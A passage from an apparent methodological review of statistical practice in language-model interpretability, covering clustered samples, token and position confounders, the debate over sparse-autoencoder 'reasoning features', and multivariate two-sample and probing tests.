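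To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same response after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Nadaf then averaged the difference in activations over the response's tokens, so each response contributed one vector, whatever its length.

For the behavioural tests, the unit of inference is the prompt cluster, meaning a prompt, its paraphrases and all answers to them. In one experiment, 5,200 answers came from only 8 prompts. In another, 2,100 answers came from 83 clusters, and 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Resampling clusters gave a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers had been independent, the interval would have been only about 25.8% to 29.6%.

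When Nadaf removed the directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.0%, a change too large for the choice of interval to matter. The choice did affect a smaller result, an equivalence test that placed an effect between −0.33 and 0.14 standard deviations, inside a margin of 0.4. The test treated 195 items from 75 prompts as independent. If additional items from the same prompt added no information, the interval would widen to about −0.48 to 0.28 and extend beyond the margin. Nadaf therefore withdraws the claim that the effect is negligible and says only that the test did not find an effect.

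### Shared templates and a single trained model

Separate prompts can also be related. A researcher might generate 1,000 prompts from ten templates by changing the names and places. With 100 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. Kaur raises this problem for safety benchmarks, where many prompts are paraphrases of one another, and recommends reporting the unit of analysis and the correlation within clusters.

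Templates can also change the effect itself. Franco and colleagues found that the circuit for identifying indirect objects differed with the order of the names or the wording of the prompt, so a unit's response may vary between templates. If the claim covers new templates, each template has to be treated as one cluster, and the sample size in this example is ten. The same rule applies to documents that share a source, such as chapters of one book. Clustering at the highest level the claim should generalise across also accounts for dependence at lower levels.

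These tests usually use only one trained model. Adding documents makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. Nadaf notes that resampling prompts keeps the trained models fixed, so when a result compares separately trained models, Nadaf also includes the variation between training runs in the interval.

Individual neurons are hard to include in such a calculation because neuron 1,234 in one training run has no counterpart in the next. A researcher can instead apply the same selection rule to each model, such as choosing the head with the highest induction score, and treat each model as one observation. Bayram's four models then give four observations, which include significant differences in opposite directions. That is enough to show that the direction is not universal, but not to explain why the models differ.

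SAE features depend on the autoencoder's training run as well as the model's. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that some features do not reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed. These unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A rare feature that separates relevant from irrelevant tokens in 100 documents may therefore be missing from the next SAE trained on the same model.

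## Token identity and position as rival explanations

Even with a correct standard error, the comparison can be biased. Relevant tokens tend to be different words from irrelevant ones and to appear in different positions, and a unit may respond to those differences rather than to the circuit. A factor that differs between the groups and also changes the activation is called a confounder. More text does not remove the bias, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

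### What else differs between the groups

The most obvious confounder is the token itself. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared the vectors a model computes at the end of a prompt with those it computes for single tokens without context. The two were very similar at every depth, and the prompt's last token was often close to the best match. They estimate that 35% to 45% of features in a public collection of SAEs for GPT-2 small mostly reconstruct common single tokens. In layer 8, 76% of features responded to at least one token preceded only by a start marker.

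Relevant tokens may also differ in frequency. The rule of Arora and colleagues leaves out very common pairs, so it tends to select rarer words. Dooms and Wilhelm found that fewer SAE features fire on common tokens than on rare ones, which would create a difference between the groups even without a circuit. The groups also differ in part of speech, because writers repeatedly mention the same people and things, so names and nouns recur.

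A repeated token always comes after its first copy, so tokens relevant to induction appear later in the document on average. The first token, which has extreme activations, is never relevant. Repetition also makes text more predictable, so a unit that tracks how surprising each token is will behave differently the second time "The cat sat on the" appears.

### A difference made of names

Suppose a unit in the invented data set averages 2 on names and 0 on all other tokens, whatever the circuit does. Names make up 60% of the relevant tokens and 5% of the irrelevant ones.

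| | Relevant tokens | Irrelevant tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All tokens | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If activations have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, Cohen's $d$ is about 1.0 and Welch's $t$ is about 25. Taking one difference per document does not help if every document has the same surplus of names among its relevant tokens.

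The raw difference has two parts. Let $p_{1c}$ and $p_{0c}$ be the shares of relevant and irrelevant tokens in class $c$, and $\bar x_{1c}$ and $\bar x_{0c}$ their mean activations. Then

$$\bar x_1-\bar x_0=\sum_c p_{1c}(\bar x_{1c}-\bar x_{0c})+\sum_c (p_{1c}-p_{0c})\,\bar x_{0c}.$$

The first sum compares tokens of the same class, and the second comes from the groups' different mixes of classes. Here the first is 0 and the second is $0.55 \times 2 = 1.1$.

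### Matching and stratification

Exact matching pairs each relevant token with an irrelevant occurrence of the same vocabulary entry at the same position in another document, and the researcher analyses the differences within pairs. This requires no assumptions about how words or positions affect the unit, but matches are scarce. In the invented data set, each position has about 98 irrelevant tokens. If words were scattered at random, a word that makes up 0.1% of the text would have a match at the same position only about 9% of the time. Allowing matches up to 25 positions away raises this to 99%. A word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would have a match only 39% of the time, even if matches at any position were allowed.

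Induction allows an easier match, because every relevant token has an earlier copy in the same document, and the first copy is irrelevant. Comparing the two copies holds the word and the document constant but makes the problem of position worse, since the relevant token always comes later. If a unit's activation drifts upwards by 0.001 standard deviations per token and the copies are 200 tokens apart, the drift alone produces a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

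Stratification is less demanding. The researcher sorts tokens into classes, such as names and other words, compares activations on relevant and irrelevant tokens within each class, and averages the differences. If the effect varies between classes, the average depends on how they are weighted. Suppose names make up 60% of the relevant tokens and 6% of the whole text, and the circuit raises the unit's activation by 1 on names and has no effect on other words. The average is then 0.60 if classes are weighted by their share of the relevant tokens, and 0.06 if they are weighted by their share of the whole text. The first figure describes the tokens on which the circuit operates, which is usually what the claim is about.

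Broad token classes leave some confounding. Suppose the unit averages 3 on rare names and 1 on common ones, and 80% of the relevant names are rare, compared with half of the irrelevant ones. Relevant names then average 2.6 and irrelevant names 2.0, a difference of 0.6 even if the circuit has no effect. Finer classes reduce this error but leave fewer tokens in each, and eventually some classes contain only relevant or only irrelevant tokens.

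### Regression adjustment

Regression handles several confounders at once. One version is

$$x_t = \alpha_{w(t)} + f(t) + \beta L_t + e_t,$$

where $\alpha_{w(t)}$ is a separate constant for each vocabulary entry, $f(t)$ is a curve for position, $L_t$ is 1 for relevant tokens and 0 for irrelevant ones, and $\beta$ is the adjusted difference. With a constant for every word, only words that occur in both groups provide information about $\beta$.

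Researchers can reduce the data they need by replacing the word constants with a few numerical properties, such as frequency. The result then depends on whether the regression assumes the right curve for each property, and the risk of error is greatest where the groups do not overlap. For example, suppose a rarity score runs from 0 to 1, with irrelevant tokens spread evenly over the lower half and relevant tokens over the upper half, and the activation is the square of the score regardless of relevance. The raw difference is 0.5, and a regression that fits a straight line to rarity still attributes 0.24 of it to relevance. The regression output does not reveal the problem, so the researcher would have to plot rarity in both groups to see that their ranges do not overlap.

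### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of a relevant token and its near miss, the same word at the same position in a changed context. When "dog" replaces the first "cat", as in the earlier example, the later "cat" keeps its embedding and frequency. In the example with names, both members of a pair would contain the same name, so the difference would be zero.

The replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original word, or every later token will shift position. Changing the earlier "cat" to "dog" also makes the later "cat" less expected and adds a second animal to the text. Using many different replacements keeps the result from depending on "dog", but the later "cat" is still new to the text in all of them. The activation of a unit that only detects whether a word has occurred before will therefore differ within every pair, even if the unit plays no part in copying what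 followed the earlier occurrence. The later token is relevant because the word occurred earlier, so no choice of text can separate detecting repetition from copying, and the researcher has to test how the unit affects the output.

Minimal pairs are also artificial, and a result on short constructed sentences may not hold in long documents. Pairs made by taking passages from ordinary documents and replacing one earlier word are closer to the text the claim is about.

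### When a word is always relevant

Matching, stratification and regression all need words that occur in both groups. If a researcher labels every "wait" as backtracking, the word never appears in the irrelevant group, and the researcher can't tell whether a unit responds to the word or to backtracking. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. If 30% of relevant tokens are words that never occur in the irrelevant group, a matched comparison covers only the other 70%, and the researcher should report that share.

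One way to separate token identity from the behaviour is to add texts that contain the cue word without the behaviour. *Beyond Token Scale* gives the example of a request to wait by an entrance, which involves no backtracking. Another way is to measure the word's own contribution. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table to the SAE with one vector per vocabulary entry, initialised to the model's activation for that token without context. The table reconstructs the part of the activation due to the word, so the SAE's features can specialise in context. In these SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token on its own.

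A researcher can make a similar adjustment without retraining an SAE by running each token alone after a start marker and subtracting the unit's activation there from its activation in the text. In the example with names, this removes the 2 from every name. The adjustment assumes that the effects of token and context add up, which is doubtful for a neuron with a nonlinear function or a feature with a threshold. It also compares a token deep in a document with one in second position.

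### Adjusting away the mechanism

Adjusting for a variable that the circuit affects can also remove part of the difference the researcher wants to measure. The induction circuit makes the model more confident about the next token. Suppose the circuit raises a measure of confidence by 1 on relevant tokens, and a later unit's activation is half that measure. The unit is 0.5 more active on relevant tokens because of the circuit, but a regression that includes confidence gives an adjusted difference of zero.

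Researchers should therefore adjust for things that are fixed before the circuit acts, such as the word and its position, and not for the circuit's effects. They can adjust for how surprising the current token is given the text before it, but not for the model's confidence about the next token, which is partly the circuit's output. It is best to estimate the surprise without the model under study, for instance from counts of word pairs, because induction at the previous position may already have made the current token less surprising to the model.

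The word can also be part of the mechanism. If a model writes "wait" and that word then causes it to revise the last step, the response to "wait" is part of how the model backtracks. Adjusting for the word would remove that response from the measured difference. The dispute over "reasoning features" is largely about this issue.

### Features chosen by reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for SAE features that take part in reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten words that were much more frequent in the model's reasoning than in reference solutions to the same problems. These words express uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively").

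Tokens from two before such a word to three after it formed the relevant group. With $\mu_i^{R}$ and $\mu_i^{N}$ as feature $i$'s mean activations inside and outside these windows, its ReasonScore is

$$\frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{0.7}-\frac{\mu_i^{N}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{N}}.$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in that group. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words, so features that respond to only one of them score lower. Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 features and judged by hand that 46 of them reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

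This design has no overlap, because every occurrence of the ten words is in the relevant group. The factor $H_i$ excludes a detector of "perhaps" but not a detector of hesitant wording in general. Besides computing the score, Galichin and colleagues steered the model by adding features to its activations while it generated text. At least six of the ten features they tested in full raised accuracy on all three benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on a mathematics competition, was four more correct answers out of 30. One feature made the reasoning on another benchmark 20.5% longer.

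Galichin and colleagues also traced when the features appear, by retraining an SAE in stages on the base model, the reasoning model and both kinds of text. None of the 46 features were present in the base model's SAE, and only 4% appeared after further training on reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 60% or 51% appeared, depending on which was introduced first. This is good evidence that the features depend on reasoning training, but that training also taught the model to write "wait" and "perhaps" in a new way, so features for these words could appear at the same time. They acknowledge that the similarity threshold behind these percentages can miss features whose direction has rotated.

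In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) inferred a feature's function from the tokens on which it was most active. They ranked features by total activation in a model told either to reason first or to answer directly. The strongest feature in the reasoning mode was highly active on intermediate calculations and on phrases such as "Wait, let's see", so they named it a "Reasoning Monitor". To support this interpretation, they suppressed the feature during the reasoning phase. Phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me" then appeared about 19 fewer times per 1,000 tokens, and the output became five times as long and more repetitive.

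The intervention shows that the feature affects the model's output, but not that its name is right. Suppressing a feature for hesitant phrases would also make those phrases rarer. Suppressing either of two other very active features also lengthened the output and disrupted the format of the answers, so part of the damage may come from suppressing any very active feature. The difference in vocabulary between the modes also varied with problem difficulty. On easy problems, Cheng and colleagues classed 6.1% of activating tokens as reasoning words in the reasoning mode and 2.9% in the direct mode. On medium problems, the figures were 5.5% and 5.3%.

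### Inserting the words into other text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features associated with reasoning respond to the reasoning itself or to words that accompany it. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

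Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why an SAE may capture a fixed cue and lose most of the varying part of reasoning. Suppose an activation during reasoning consists of a cue of size $a$ along one direction and a varying part of typical size $b$ spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. An SAE with a penalty $\lambda$ on total activation shrinks every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a=b=1$, $\lambda/2=0.3$ and 100 other directions, the cue keeps 70% of its size. The other coordinates are typically only 0.1 each, so less than 0.1% of their total squared size survives. The calculation assumes that different instances of reasoning share no direction except the cue, which is part of the dispute, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation.

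Ma and colleagues first compared reasoning text, which was either worked mathematics problems or general questions with written-out reasoning, with other text from the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each text. From the features that met thresholds for Cohen's $d$, the AUC and a corrected Mann-Whitney test, they selected the 100 with the highest $d$ as candidates.

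For each candidate feature, they then found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning corpus. They inserted a few of these into texts from the Pile in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding a three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered texts with the unaltered ones and classified the feature by the largest $d$ among the eight.

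The main results cover 14 configurations, made up of seven combinations of model and layer from three models, each tested on two reasoning corpora. In these, between 45% and 90% of the 100 candidates showed at least a small increase. The count of 22 configurations appears to include six more from other models and two that rank the features differently, and the range across all 22 is 43% to 96%. The table gives results for the main 14 under stricter definitions of a response.

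| Smallest $d$ that counts as a response | Range over 14 configurations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45–90% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 29–75% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 23–66% | 44% |

That left 364 features whose activation hardly rose. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them using Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. For each feature, Gemini proposed what it detects and wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it, along with paraphrases of reasoning that should not. A text without reasoning counted if it reached half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning corpus, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. None of the 117 features examined in the additional models passed either.

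### How much the test proves

The t-test treats the altered texts and the originals as unrelated, although they are the same texts with and without insertions. This has little effect on the classification, because with 500 texts in each group a $d$ of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.002, so every classification depends on the cut-off for $d$. The pairing matters more for $d$ itself, which is the change divided by the variation between texts. If a feature rises by 0.15 standard deviations and its values in the two versions have a correlation of 0.9, a paired test gives a $t$ of about 7.5, yet the feature counts as unresponsive. The study therefore probably understates how many features respond to words.

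Even with the largest of eight effects used for each feature, chance would push fewer than 1% of unresponsive features past 0.2. But the result then means only that a feature responds to at least one kind of insertion. In the one configuration with a breakdown by method, putting tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of features. Activations near the start of a text are unusual, and the comparison is with unaltered text instead of text with neutral words inserted. Some of the increase may therefore come from position or from the disruption caused by inserting tokens, which is the same kind of confounding the study was meant to expose.

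A feature that responds to words may also respond to context. In the same configuration, which had the fewest responsive features among the main 14, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning. The inserted words therefore reproduce 94% of the difference in means between ordinary text and reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the inserted words reproduce only 36% of the difference in medians.

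The result of zero out of 248 depends heavily on the definition. The search stops once it has three texts of each kind, and Gemini could write up to 50 of each, so a feature that is right 95% of the time could still fail. However, of the 153 features for which the paper gives details, three quarters failed within two rounds.

The test also depends on what Gemini classifies as reasoning, and some of its published examples are debatable. One text "without reasoning" is a first-person, step-by-step plan for packing china, and planning is arguably a form of reasoning. One paraphrase replaces someone's thoughts about where AI is advancing with a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. If a feature is inactive on this paraphrase, that may be because the reasoning is gone. The measured activations are objective, but the same model wrote the texts, labeled them as reasoning or not,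 and evaluated the feature. Independent human labels would strengthen the verdict, as would a positive control, such as an artificial feature built to track reasoning, which the procedure should accept.

The corpora differ in more than reasoning. Ma and colleagues selected 100 features with each of the two reasoning corpora, and the two lists shared only 11 to 32 features. Many candidates therefore seem to reflect the subject or style of one corpus. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between 1,000 pieces of reasoning that earned a high reward and 1,000 that earned a low one. Both groups have the same format and exclude very short, repetitive and non-English texts. They can still differ in whether the solution is complete, which is the confounder named in the title.

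For the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. They chose candidates by Cohen's $d$, so their results do not directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had selected. However, 59% to 77% of the candidates from the same SAE responded to inserted words. Steering is also inconclusive because, as Ma and colleagues point out, amplifying a feature for "wait" could make the model write the word more often and reason for longer even if the feature does not represent reasoning. When they steered three features in another model, accuracy either stayed the same or fell, by up to 24 percentage points.

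The two groups are partly making different claims. The insertion test is strong evidence that most candidate features do not represent reasoning independently of wording. A feature could still help the model reason by producing or reading certain words. We would expect such a feature to respond to those words, and the steering results give this second claim some support.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, and the result may also depend on how the SAE was trained. *Beyond Token Scale* searched for features of kinds of reasoning such as planning and backtracking, and fixed each feature and its cut-off before testing it on rewritten passages. An SAE trained on single tokens detected the original passages best. An SAE trained on averages over longer chunks was far better at detecting backtracking without cue words, and it mostly did not respond to passages that kept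 the cue words but contained no reasoning. However, because it averages over a chunk, it cannot show which tokens in the chunk are relevant.

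## Comparing whole activation vectors

The tests so far compare one number per token. They can miss a circuit that writes along a direction spread over many coordinates, or that changes how coordinates vary together, because no single coordinate has to differ much between relevant and irrelevant tokens. Multivariate tests compare whole vectors and can detect such differences. On language-model activations, they nearly always detect some difference, so the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of test.

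### What single coordinates miss

Suppose each of 4,096 independent coordinates is, on average, 0.05 standard deviations higher on relevant tokens. A single coordinate then has an AUC of only 0.51. But the small shifts add up along the direction that weights all coordinates equally, where the group means are 3.2 standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.99.

The two groups can also differ when each coordinate has the same distribution in both. Suppose two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each follow $N(0,1)$ in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 on relevant tokens and 0 on irrelevant ones. No test on either coordinate alone can detect this, even if it compares whole distributions. The groups do differ in $x_1 - x_2$, which has a variance of 0.4 on relevant tokens and 2 on irrelevant ones. A test that compares only means would still miss this, because the means are equal along every direction.

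### Hotelling's T²

Hotelling's test extends the t-test to vectors. With mean vectors $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ and the pooled covariance matrix $S$, the statistic is

$$T^2 = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0}\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_0)^\top S^{-1}(\bar x_1-\bar x_0).$$

For one coordinate, this statistic is the square of Student's t. For several, it is the largest squared t-statistic along any direction, and its null distribution accounts for taking this maximum. The null hypothesis is that the mean vectors are equal, so the test can't detect the difference in correlation described above. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives an exact null distribution for normal data, which requires $n_1+n_0 > p+1$, where $p$ is the number of coordinates.

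The invented data set has 50,000 tokens for 4,096 coordinates, but the tokens come from only 100 documents. Taking one difference vector per document leaves 100 independent observations, and the one-sample version of the test needs more observations than coordinates. With 100 or more coordinates, there is usually a direction along which all 100 differences have the same value. The t-statistic along that direction is infinite, and $S$ has no inverse.

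The test loses power well before that point. Suppose the true mean difference is half a standard deviation along the best direction. With 100 documents, Hotelling's test detects it about 93% of the time if the vectors have 10 coordinates, but about 11% of the time if they have 90. *Mean Test with Fewer Observation than Dimension and Ratio Unbiased Estimator* (2021) cites a 1996 proof that the two-sample test is inconsistent when dimension and sample size are comparable, which means its power need not approach 100% as the sample grows if the dimension grows with it.

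*A Pairwise Hotelling Method for Testing High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2020) sorts the remedies into three groups. Some tests leave out the covariance matrix, some keep only its diagonal or diagonal blocks, and others stabilise the estimate so that it has an inverse. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) instead projects the vectors onto a few random dimensions and applies Hotelling's test there. If all coordinates are independent and have equal variances, projecting 4,096 dimensions onto 40 keeps only about 1% of the squared difference between the means on average. The result also depends on which projection is drawn. *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (2026) therefore combines evidence from many projections.

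For documents that contain both kinds of token, the sign-flip test is simpler. The researcher averages the 100 difference vectors and uses the squared length of the average as the statistic, then recomputes it after reversing the signs of whole vectors at random. The test requires no matrix inverse and works with any number of coordinates, although coordinates with large variances dominate the squared length.

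### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe tests based on a statistic that can detect any kind of difference between two distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looks for a smooth function that is high on one group and low on the other, and measures how far apart its two averages can be. A kernel $k$, which scores the similarity of two vectors, defines what counts as smooth. The squared MMD is

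$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E\,k(x,x') + \mathbb E\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the relevant tokens and $y$ and $y'$ from the irrelevant ones. It is large when tokens resemble others in their own group more than tokens in the other group.

The kernel determines which differences count. With $k(x,y) = x^\top y$, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also registers variances and correlations, but as Gretton and colleagues note, it can't separate distributions that differ only in kurtosis. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

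$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

for which the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets the distance at which two vectors stop counting as similar. By a common rule, the median heuristic, $\gamma^2$ is the median squared distance between pairs of observations.

In the example with two coordinates and $\gamma^2 = 4$, the squared MMD is about 0.025. This number means little by itself because, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, doubling the kernel doubles the squared MMD, so values from different kernels are not comparable. The paper instead compares kernels by the power of a permutation test. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) recommends permutation because it keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level for any sample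 size. That guarantee assumes exchangeable observations, so the shuffling has to account for which tokens share a document, just as for a single unit.

Computing the MMD takes time proportional to the square of the sample size. The 50,000 tokens form about 1.25 billion pairs, and each shuffle requires another sum over them, so researchers usually take a subsample or use a faster approximation. The MMD also lets researchers see where the groups differ by reading the tokens on which the witness function is highest. This function, which has the largest gap between the groups, is the average similarity to relevant tokens minus the average similarity to irrelevant ones.

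*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) uses the MMD to compare the hidden states of retrieved source text with those of the language model's response, and approximates the null distribution with a bootstrap.

A test that can detect any difference may still have low power in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) compares two normal distributions that differ by 1 in the first coordinate and are otherwise identical. As more identical coordinates are added, the MMD's power falls at every bandwidth tried. The median heuristic did best in this experiment, which used a Gaussian kernel, but larger bandwidths did better in a second experiment with a different kernel and distribution. Small bandwidths are especially risky. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing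 under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) finds that power to detect a difference in means is poor when the bandwidth $\gamma$ grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension.

### Energy distance and sliced Wasserstein distance

The energy distance uses ordinary distances and needs no bandwidth:

$$2\,\mathbb E\lVert x-y\rVert - \mathbb E\lVert x-x'\rVert - \mathbb E\lVert y-y'\rVert$$

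The energy distance compares the average distance between activations in different groups with the average distances between activations in the same group. If the distributions have finite means, it is zero only when they are identical. It is a form of MMD. In the two-coordinate example, the energy distance is about 0.05.

The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the problem to one dimension:

1. Draw a random direction and project all vectors onto it.
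2. Calculate the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two groups of projected values.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

In the two-coordinate example, the distance is zero along either axis, 0.44 along the direction of $x_1 - x_2$, and 0.22 on average. Averaging works less well in high dimensions. If the groups differ by a shift along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, the shift along a typical random direction is only about 1/64 as large. A researcher can instead search for the direction with the largest distance, but then has to measure that distance on tokens not used in the search.

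Both statistics need a permutation test for a p-value.

### Large coordinates and whitening

These distances all depend on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1, and the relevant tokens are higher by 1 in the second. The shift adds 1 to an average squared distance of about 20,000, so the MMD and the energy distance barely change. If both coordinates had a standard deviation of 1, the shift would add 1 to an average squared distance of 4.

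Real models have such coordinates. In *Latent Performance Profiling*, the coordinate with the largest variance had about 9% of the total variance on average. If the other coordinates of a 4,096-entry vector are normal, independent and share the rest equally, it accounts for about 98% of the variation in squared distance across pairs of tokens. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the median heuristic chooses a bandwidth $\gamma$ with $\gamma^2$ roughly twice the sum of the variances, so a few coordinates with large variances can make the kernel too wide for the test to detect changes in the others.

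A single token can also dominate an average of activation vectors. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged vectors over all tokens and found a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs. One token near the start of the text caused this, and the paper excluded the first position from then on.

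Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation removes differences in scale but leaves correlations. Whitening removes both:

$$z = S^{-1/2}(x-\bar x)$$

Whitening transforms the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1. Hotelling's $T^2$ does this implicitly, because it is proportional to the squared distance between the whitened means. Whitening the data first therefore does not change $T^2$, but it can change the MMD, the energy distance and the sliced Wasserstein distance.

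Whitening gives directions that barely vary as much weight as those that vary greatly. The small variation may be a signal or only rounding errors. Whitening also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix. With few independent documents, the smallest estimated variances are much too low, and dividing by them inflates noise. Keeping only the largest 50 principal components (the directions with the most variance) before whitening is safer but discards any signal outside them. For a valid permutation test, the researcher should calculate the transformation without using the labels, or recalculate it after every shuffle.

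### A classifier as a test

Interpretability researchers already train classifiers on activations, which they call probes. A probe's accuracy can serve as a test statistic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for two groups of equal size:

1. Label the observations by group.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
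3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the number of correct answers with a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

With 1,000 independent test tokens, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 53% would exceed this threshold about 60% of the time, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. A larger test set increases power, but it leaves less data for training, which may lower accuracy.

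The type of classifier determines which differences the test can detect. In the two-coordinate example, the best possible classifier is right about 69% of the time on balanced groups, but logistic regression, the usual linear probe, does no better than chance because its best weights are zero when the means are equal.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two drawbacks of using a classifier's held-out accuracy to test whether two samples differ. Training uses up part of the data, and accuracy discards information by recording only whether each prediction is right. But *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) found that the loss of power can be modest. For two normal distributions with the same known covariance, the power of a test based on a simple linear classifier's held-out accuracy improves at the best possible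 rate as the sample grows.

Unequal group sizes are a more practical problem. In the invented data set, a classifier that labels every token "irrelevant" is 98% accurate. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) restricts the binomial test to groups of equal size and notes that a random forest may learn to always predict the majority class. The researcher can sample 1,000 irrelevant tokens to match the number of relevant ones, or keep all tokens and calculate the AUC of the classifier's scores on the test set.

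**Splitting by document.** The binomial distribution assumes independent observations, and shuffling individual tokens puts parts of the same document in both the training and test sets. Suppose a researcher randomly labels 50 of 100 documents as relevant. A flexible classifier can learn to recognise each document by its subject and vocabulary. Its accuracy could then be close to 100% on held-out tokens from the same documents, but about 50% on new documents. In 4,096 dimensions, even a linear classifier can separate the average vectors of 100 documents into any two groups.

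The problem is smaller when every document contains both kinds of token, but it remains. A surname that appears six times in one article provides five relevant tokens, and a classifier that sees some of them in training can recognise the rest by the name. Each document should therefore go entirely into the training set or the test set. Test tokens from the same document are still related, so the researcher should calculate the accuracy or AUC for each held-out document and base the standard error on the variation between documents.

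### Why the test almost always rejects

The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, so its vectors encode the token's identity before any circuit acts, and the token can usually still be identified in later layers. If the relevant and irrelevant sets contain different mixes of tokens, their vectors have different distributions whatever the circuit does. A sensitive test with enough text will then reject the null hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

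A probe can reach high accuracy without detecting anything about induction. In the earlier example, names made up 60% of relevant tokens and 5% of irrelevant ones. A probe that detects only names would label 60% of relevant tokens and 95% of irrelevant ones correctly, which gives 77.5% accuracy on balanced groups.

Minimal pairs and comparisons within one word avoid this, as they do for single units. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proposes a more general solution, a classifier test that weights the observations in one group so that a confounder, such as the word, has the same distribution in both. The expected weighted accuracy is then 1/2 if the vectors differ in no other way. The researcher has to estimate the weights, and the method can't compare words that occur in only one group.

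### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Most probing studies keep the ordinary comparison and add a baseline. The simplest baseline is the same probe trained on shuffled labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for probes of geographical knowledge and reported how much lower the error was with the real labels. Shuffling destroys every link between label and vector, including the link through the word's identity, so a probe that only recognises names will easily beat this baseline.

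*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a baseline called a control task, which gives each vocabulary word a random label that stays the same in every context. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes that predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates transformers such as BERT. Selectivity is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

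| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

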